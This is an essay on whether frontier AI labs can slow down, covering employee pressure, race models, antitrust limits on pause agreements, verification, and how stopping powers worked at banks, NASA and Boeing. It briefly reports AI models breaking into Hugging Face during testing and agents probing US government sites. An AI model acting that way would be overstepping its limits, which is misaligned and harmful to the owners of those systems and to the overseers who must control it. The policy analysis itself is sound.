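Contracts have silenced people more effectively than threats of dismissal. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and said it would not take anyone's shares. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had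 contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

Such an agreement lowers p and does the company very little harm, because outsiders may never learn that anyone had something to say. The episode also shows that publicity can work quickly, since OpenAI gave up the terms within days without losing a lawsuit or paying a fine. But the terms had little commercial value, and delaying a new model would have cost OpenAI far more.

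### Leaving and staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

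Robinson's departure is especially informative because outsiders rely on the documents his team produced. The public can learn from a resignation that something is wrong, even when confidentiality prevents the person from explaining what. The company also loses a skilled employee and finds it harder to hire others who have the same worries.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went further and urged such employees to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). There is a good argument for this. Safety researchers make models more useful as well as safer, and their presence reassures customers and legislators that careful people are in charge. If they cannot stop a dangerous release, they may be lending their reputations to a company that will go ahead anyway. If they left, they could work for an evaluator or a regulator, which both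 need people who know how a lab operates.

The case for worried employees to stay is that their replacements may care less. Someone has to run the dangerous-capability tests, and a lab that loses its most worried employees will have fewer people willing to report a bad result. OpenAI's superalignment team seems to have lost computing power because it lost Ilya Sutskever's influence. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. Someone with those views could reasonably want to be there when the riskier models arrive.

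Whether it is better to stay or resign depends on what the job allows a person to do. An engineer whose work mostly speeds up the next model has little power to restrain the company from inside. A reviewer who must sign off on a release has much more, because they can refuse. The company must then hold the model back, overrule the reviewer or find someone else to approve it, and the last two leave a record that a board, an evaluator or a court could later examine. The company avoids this choice if the reviewer resigns before being asked to sign.

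Employees have most influence when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did when they brought back Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Safety staff could make a similar threat in advance, for example by pledging to resign if management released a model over the objections of its safety committee. Management would then risk losing them if it overrode the committee, whereas staff who had already left could no longer make the threat. But enough people whom the lab could not easily replace would have to sign the pledge, and many of them would be risking unvested shares.

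## Whether one lab can hold back while its rivals advance

Even a lab whose directors and staff all want to wait has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Suppose two equally capable labs must each choose whether to keep advancing or hold back until their safeguards are ready. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to each lab.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B advances |
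|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **Lab A advances** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by advancing. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if B advances. B faces the same choice, so both advance and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the frontier labs.

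Now suppose that any lab that advances incurs a penalty of 3. If its rival holds back, a lab gets 7 by advancing and 8 by holding back too. If its rival advances, it gets 1 by advancing and 2 by holding back. Each lab does better by holding back in both cases, so both get 8 and neither incurs the penalty.

Any penalty above 2 would work if it were reliably enforced. If the labs expect to escape a penalty of 3 half the time, the average penalty is only 1.5, and both advance again. The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If only A faces it, A holds back, B advances, and A gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get with no penalty. A careful lab therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals regulated too.

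Labs that face the same choice repeatedly can punish each other for advancing. A lab that advances while its rival holds back gains 2 at once, but loses 4 in every later round if the rival never holds back again. With these figures, holding back is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one in three after every round. But punishment is possible only if the rival notices the breach, and a lab that expects automated research to give it a permanent lead may not expect another round.

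### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe.

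A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With an e of 1, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If e is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

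In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing progress, although the model doesn't cover teams that use the information to check that rivals are keeping an agreement.

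The model assumes that one team wins everything, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that safety always slows a team down. In reality, labs release a series of AI systems and can become more careful after an accident, and some safety work makes a product better. These differences make the real race less dangerous than the modeled one. However, teams in the model count a disaster as a total loss, while shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and this difference makes the real race more dangerous.

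### The argument against pausing alone

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop and used a version of this reasoning to justify the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

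Whether the argument against pausing is sound depends on how much the careful lab reduces its rivals' risks. Suppose its model carries a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and two rivals' models carry 5% each. If these risks are independent, the total is about 11.6%. If the careful lab pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 9.8%. Pausing increases the total only if each rival's risk would rise above about 6% without the careful lab.

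One lab's restraint could spread if rivals copy its safety methods, or if its example persuades legislators to demand more of every lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

But the lab's presence can also make its rivals less careful. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can still raise standards, though less powerfully, when it is not the leader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both points to argue that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and that it has less need to be first if it could set an example from second place.

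Any lab can argue that it should keep going because its rivals are less careful, since each may believe that it is the careful one. Suppose five labs each run a 2% risk. If each goes ahead because its own 2% seems small beside the risk from the others, the total risk is nearly 10%. Outsiders therefore need evidence that helps them tell whether a lab is only making an excuse.

| Question | Evidence that the argument is sound | Evidence that it is an excuse |
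|---|---|---|
| Would a rival soon reach the same capability? | Outside tests put the rival weeks behind | The lab relies on its own guess |
| Is the lab more careful? | Evaluators with access to several labs say so | The lab grades itself |
| Does its presence make rivals safer? | Rivals have adopted its methods | Rivals have mainly copied its capabilities |
| Does it slow down when it has room to? | It waits when it has a clear lead | It finds a new reason to hurry |
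| Does it want rules that would bind everyone? | It supports specific laws with penalties | It praises coordination but opposes such laws |

Anthropic's policy would produce some of this evidence. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the dangers of other companies' models, its Risk Report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic writes the report itself, so outside reviewers would still need to check it.

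The choice is also less stark than the argument suggests. A lab with a six-month lead can wait three months and still be ahead.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release. This makes sense when the rival has published the model's weights. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain weapon, refusing the same question in ChatGPT protects very few people. Relaxing the safeguards makes less sense if OpenAI's model is easier to use or gives better answers, because more people could then make the weapon.

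A weakness of the clause is that the least careful developer triggers it. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8, and a rival releases a model at 3. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but a 4 would be enough. If every lab had the same clause, one reckless release could lower the industry's standard from 8 to 4. The main protection against this is OpenAI's own judgement of how much an adjustment would add to the overall risk.

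Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works in the other direction, but one careless competitor is enough to switch it off.

OpenAI went much further in its 2018 Charter. It promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, this promise reduces e, since a team that would help the winner minds losing less. It could also let the leader slow down without fear that OpenAI would overtake it.

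OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it is hard to enforce because OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are to building AGI. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival could not know in advance what help it would get. OpenAI could keep competing indefinitely by finding fault with each rival's safety record. Its investors would probably encourage this, since they invested in a company that expects to win.

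### Proposals to slow down together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling on all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. By mid-2026 the labs themselves were discussing a pause.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the Council on Foreign Relations dates to 4 June, considered what should happen if AI systems began designing their own successors. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, because that "would change who the front-runner is" without creating wider deliberation (quoted in Dawn). Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Anthropic expected to slow down too if its rivals verifiably did.

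A lab that means this has different payoffs from those in the first table. If it fears its own model enough that advancing alone is worth only 7, it would hold back if it knew its rival would, because holding back together is worth 8. It would still advance if its rival did. Two such labs need proof of what each other is doing more than they need a penalty for advancing.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs, but that those labs might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie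 promises it's being responsible*).

Days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted labs to take more time to make their models safe, not to stop training. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

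Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, made the proposal. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader best, though this doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

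Two wider agreements followed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

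| Proposal | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June essay | Conditions for a verified joint pause | Nobody |
| Employees' July statement | A request for government help | Nobody |
| Amodei's September plan | Evaluators, common limits, then global talks | Anthropic has committed to evaluators only, and can withdraw |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and checks, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody legally, although Donald Trump called it morally binding |
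| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nobody, and it has no deadlines or common risk limits |

Only Anthropic's commitment to evaluators has a clear downside to overriding it, and that commitment makes Anthropic easier to monitor but doesn't slow it down. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call limits how fast a signatory may advance.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

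In the two-lab game, the labs could each get 8 by signing a contract with a penalty for advancing, but US law may forbid that contract. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is one of the clearest examples. Courts usually treat such agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal without asking whether they did any good.

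*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab decides independently whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's products. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

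Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help. An association of engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe that would harm people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

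In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation does not show that any agreement existed, but it gives every lab's lawyers a reason to keep their executives from discussing release dates with rivals.

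AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

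Their suspicion is reasonable, since labs allowed to agree on how fast to improve their models could also avoid competing on price. A narrower exemption could cover only pauses triggered by an independent test, and expire unless regulators renewed it. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Felstead would like regulators to clarify the rules, but thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

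### How labs could check on one another

A joint slowdown needs a measure that every lab can apply. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before post-training. He proposed that each lab adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

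This design needs no contract, because each lab could adopt the limits on its own. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. A lab could therefore stay at the limit and keep making its model more capable.

Rivals also cannot judge a lab's position from its products. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer, so an inspector who looked only for enormous training runs could miss important ones.

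Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measurements come closer to the activity that worries Amodei, but outsiders would need access to confirm them. Even with access, they may not be able to draw a clear conclusion. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were uncertain too.

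Inspectors could more reliably check simpler facts, such as whether a particular cluster of chips is running a training job. A pause agreement based on such facts would be cruder than one based on capabilities, but harder for a lab to argue its way out of.

### China, open weights and the US government

An agreement among American labs would leave out the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the American frontier. If American labs stopped for longer than that, Chinese labs could take the lead. However, followers learn from the leaders' published methods and from the answers of the leaders' models, so they might slow down as well, though nobody knows by how much. Open weights also make a slowdown harder to maintain, because anyone with enough chips can keep modifying a model after its developer has stopped.

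Anthropic warned in a June essay that a bad actor could use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China while maintaining export controls on chips, which would limit the gains from cheating. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

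The US government has taken a small step towards cooperation. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, and the White House has announced a hotline for reporting incidents. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His reason was that "we're leading China by a lot". Amodei argues instead that this lead gives American companies time to be careful.

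Congress could impose a penalty on every American lab without waiting for China, and the labs would no longer need to risk an illegal pact. They would then be in the same position as lab A when only A faces the penalty, except that they would have a head start over Chinese labs. The law would be easiest to sustain if the pauses it required were shorter than that lead and export controls kept Chinese labs from closing the gap during them.

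## How stopping powers have worked in banks, spaceflight and aviation

Until a law or an agreement binds every lab, restraint depends largely on people inside each company who can refuse a release. OpenAI's safety committee has had that power only since 2024, which is too short a time to judge it. Banks, NASA and Boeing have relied on people with similar powers for decades, and after their worst failures investigators published what had gone wrong.

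### What a bank's risk officer is worth

A chief risk officer measures how much a bank as a whole could lose and tries to stop its traders and lenders from risking too much of its money. Traders collect bonuses in good years, while others bear most of the losses in bad years, so the officer often has to refuse people who bring in the profits.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with powerful risk officers lose less. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six facts about each company:

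- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six facts using a statistical method that gives most weight to those that tend to go together. The pay comparison is partly guesswork, because companies disclose only their five highest salaries. Where the risk officer was not among the five, the researchers assumed that the officer earned just less than the fifth.

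Their main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which was typically 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk about 5% lower the following year, or a fall of 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13%, which would make the fall 4.1%. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008. These reductions are useful, but most of the tail risk remained even at banks with strong risk officers.

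A cautious bank may choose both a powerful risk officer and safer loans, in which case giving a reckless bank the same officer would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this, because the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not of a culture that changes. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A bank tends to follow its peers, and the peers' decisions should not otherwise affect its losses years later. The link held in this test and in another that allowed for a bank's past losses. But banks of similar size may share lines of business, which would weaken the first test, and the researchers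 thought the two explanations very hard to separate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a cleaner experiment. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a study that compared the banks that had to change with banks that already complied and with slightly smaller, exempt banks. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk fell significantly in 3%, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest.

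The two findings conflict less than they seem. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the Dodd-Frank study, points out that Ellul and Yerramilli defined a risk officer so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Their later results therefore depend on how much standing the officer had, while the Dodd-Frank study tested whether having an officer or a committee mattered.

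Whom a bank's risk officer reports to may matter more than the officer's title. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns during the crisis than other banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Having a risk committee made no clear difference.

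*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found that banks forced to set up a risk committee became no safer. Banks that had chosen to have one were less prone to extreme losses, although their share prices varied more from day to day. Interviews with committee chairs suggested that the committees questioned management but spent much of their time on tasks required by regulators, though chairs have an obvious reason to describe their own committees as active.

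A risk officer can even lead a bank to take more risk. Kim Pernell and two colleagues studied the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. Risk managers had lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to raise profits. Pernell also suspects that other managers took less care once someone else was responsible for risk. Safety staff at an AI lab would be tempted to seek influence in a similar way if management valued them mainly for getting models approved quickly.

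JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted. A law that only required AI labs to appoint a safety officer could easily have as little effect as Dodd-Frank's rule on risk committees.

### How the burden of proof moved before Challenger

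On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold. That evening the company advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

Under NASA's normal procedure, each contractor had to certify that its part of the shuttle was ready, so doubt should have stopped the launch. But the launch had been delayed five times, and NASA officials objected that the engineers could not prove the O-rings would fail. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager on the call, says such proof was impossible and the engineers could show only that the risk was rising significantly (The Public's Radio carried his account 40 years later).

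Suppose the engineers had put the chance of failure at one in five. The normal rule required proof that the launch was safe, so it would have stopped the launch. Under the reversed rule, the launch would have gone ahead on the same evidence and with the same written procedure, because nobody could have proved that it would fail.

Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

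The officials who gave the final order to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought the officials would probably have stopped the launch if they had known everything. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at one of NASA's centres, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management.

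The manager of NASA's booster project had also placed a formal restriction on launches in July 1985 because of damage to an O-ring, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials knew of neither the restriction nor the waivers. Making an exemption expire after each use therefore gives little protection if the same person can keep renewing it without having to tell their superiors.

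### Columbia and the technical authority

Foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had once again been expected to show that the situation was unsafe.

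The Challenger inquiry had criticised a "silent safety" system that was short of staff, independence and authority. After that criticism, the board had hoped to find a vigorous safety organisation, but it found many of the same weaknesses. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not do detailed analysis of their own, so cost and schedule pressure could influence them without anyone intending it.

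The board proposed an independent technical authority. Its engineers would set technical requirements, and only they could waive them. They would also decide which problems counted as anomalies and check that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, not through the shuttle budget, according to *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* in The Christian Science Monitor, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in an article by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA would also have to report its progress to Congress every year.

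NASA eventually divided the authority among engineering, safety and medical specialists outside the programmes' chain of command. They can refuse to waive a standard, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can take a formal dissent as high as NASA's administrator. The administrator makes the final decision, so the specialists can veto programme managers' decisions but not the administrator's.

NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery in July 2006 because foam might again come off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, but that does not prove Griffin was right, because risky flights usually end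 well. He did, however, make the decision knowing who objected and why, which nobody at his level had known before the Challenger launch in 1986.

The evidence from Boeing's Starliner capsule is less encouraging. Several thrusters failed in June 2024 as the capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA later sent it home empty, although Boeing thought it could carry them safely. But an investigation published in February 2026 found that NASA had at times put its wish to have two companies able to carry crews ahead of technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called "decision-making and leadership" the most troubling failure, Scientific American reported.

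NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that NASA classified the flight as its most serious kind of mishap only when it released that investigation, some 20 months after the thrusters failed. The Columbia board had wanted independent engineers to decide what counted as an anomaly, partly to prevent such delays. The technical authority may still have prevented other accidents without much notice, because a launch that specialists stop attracts far less attention than one that goes wrong.

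### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aircraft manufacturers, unlike NASA, have had an outside regulator that can keep their products off the market. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve designs on its behalf.

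The FAA used to appoint these people individually, and they dealt directly with the agency. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them itself. They still represented the FAA, but Boeing set their pay and decided their promotions. The FAA also handed over more of the work as the 737 MAX neared approval. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

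The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. An investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, and none of them told the agency.

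The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At the FAA, managers sided with Boeing when some of the agency's own specialists wanted more protection for the MAX's rudder cables. An outside regulator can therefore come under the same pressure as an internal reviewer, especially when it depends on the company for expertise.

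Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees can speak to FAA staff directly. Supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose information about critical systems. Before the FAA delegates work on new safety-critical features, it must examine them and the assumptions about how pilots will respond to them.

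In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish someone through their salary or through the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, so the certification reforms would not have caught it. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. The cap cost Boeing sales every month, and the company could not rewrite it or replace the people who imposed it. No regulator has comparable power over an American AI lab.

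### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

Four conditions recur across these cases. Reviewers' funding and careers must not be controlled by the project's managers. Reviewers must be able to get information without relying on those managers to pass it on. Their objections must be recorded and reach whoever makes the final decision. Someone outside the organisation must be able to act if the decision-maker ignores those objections.

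| Condition | Closest arrangement at OpenAI | Closest arrangement at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate money and careers | Most members of the safety committee also sit on the company's board, and no full-time staff are publicly known | The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee, but METR's evaluators accept no payment |
| Direct information | Management briefs the committee, and Transluce will also send it findings | METR's team has roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk staff |
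| Recorded dissent | The committee publishes no votes or reasons | Staff can report breaches anonymously, and METR can publish its disagreements |
| Outside appeal | Two state attorneys general can sue | The trust can replace four of seven directors but can rarely block a release |

Each condition is weak without the others. Thiokol's engineers put their objection in writing, but it never reached the people at the top. Boeing's employees could go to a regulator, but many feared that doing so would hurt their careers. Scolese and O'Connor had secure positions and were heard, but Griffin could still overrule them. A lab could easily strengthen a refusal by automatically sending its board every written objection, with the name of the manager who overruled it.

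The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Investigators start from a disaster, so they seldom examine organisations that had the same faults but avoided disaster, or that met all four conditions and failed anyway. The bank studies avoid this problem by including banks that did well, but they find only modest effects, and they measure losses to shareholders instead of harm to the public.

### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

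Engineers in the older industries usually know what they are trying to prove. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a manufacturer can test parts and add up their failure rates. Thiokol's engineers could point to a temperature below which they had no good data. AI labs have no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its users or help an attacker, and no reliable way to measure how often it does. A reviewer who rejects a model therefore has to rely on judgement, and is easier to overrule than an engineer who can show that a part failed.

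AI labs also work much faster. The FAA spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX, while the reviewers of Claude Mythos Preview had 24 hours before Anthropic's staff began using it more widely. Passing a specialist's objection up through several levels of management could take longer than the interval between two models. Labs would need to decide in advance who hears an appeal and how quickly, and hold the model back until that person rules on it.

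A shuttle launch is also a single event that a reviewer can stop, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before there was a release to refuse. But a lab can withdraw a model after release if it runs only on the lab's own servers, while nobody can call back a shuttle after lift-off. A late refusal should therefore be more useful at a lab than it was at NASA.

AI also differs from aviation and banking in who gets hurt. Passengers can refuse to board an aircraft they distrust, and a bank's shareholders lose money when its bets go wrong, so both industries have some commercial reason to listen to people who warn of danger. A lab's customers may not leave over a danger to somebody else, so an outside body matters more for AI than it did for aircraft.

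## When AI labs stopped in 2026, and who decided

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a finished model and paused some training. As far as the public knows, no regulator ordered them to. Their decisions are therefore the best evidence so far on whether labs will slow down when nobody can force them to, although the companies have kept many of the details private.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

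In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking, only to selected partners. The initiative, called Project Glasswing, gave defenders a head start. That month OpenAI was planning a similar release to a small group of partners, according to an Axios report relayed by Slashdot (2026).

Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

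Anthropic's written promises to delay did not apply, because they cover only models that could automate AI research. The company's trust had no vote on the release. The restriction applied only to customers, and Anthropic's own staff used the model widely.

### OpenAI's first pause

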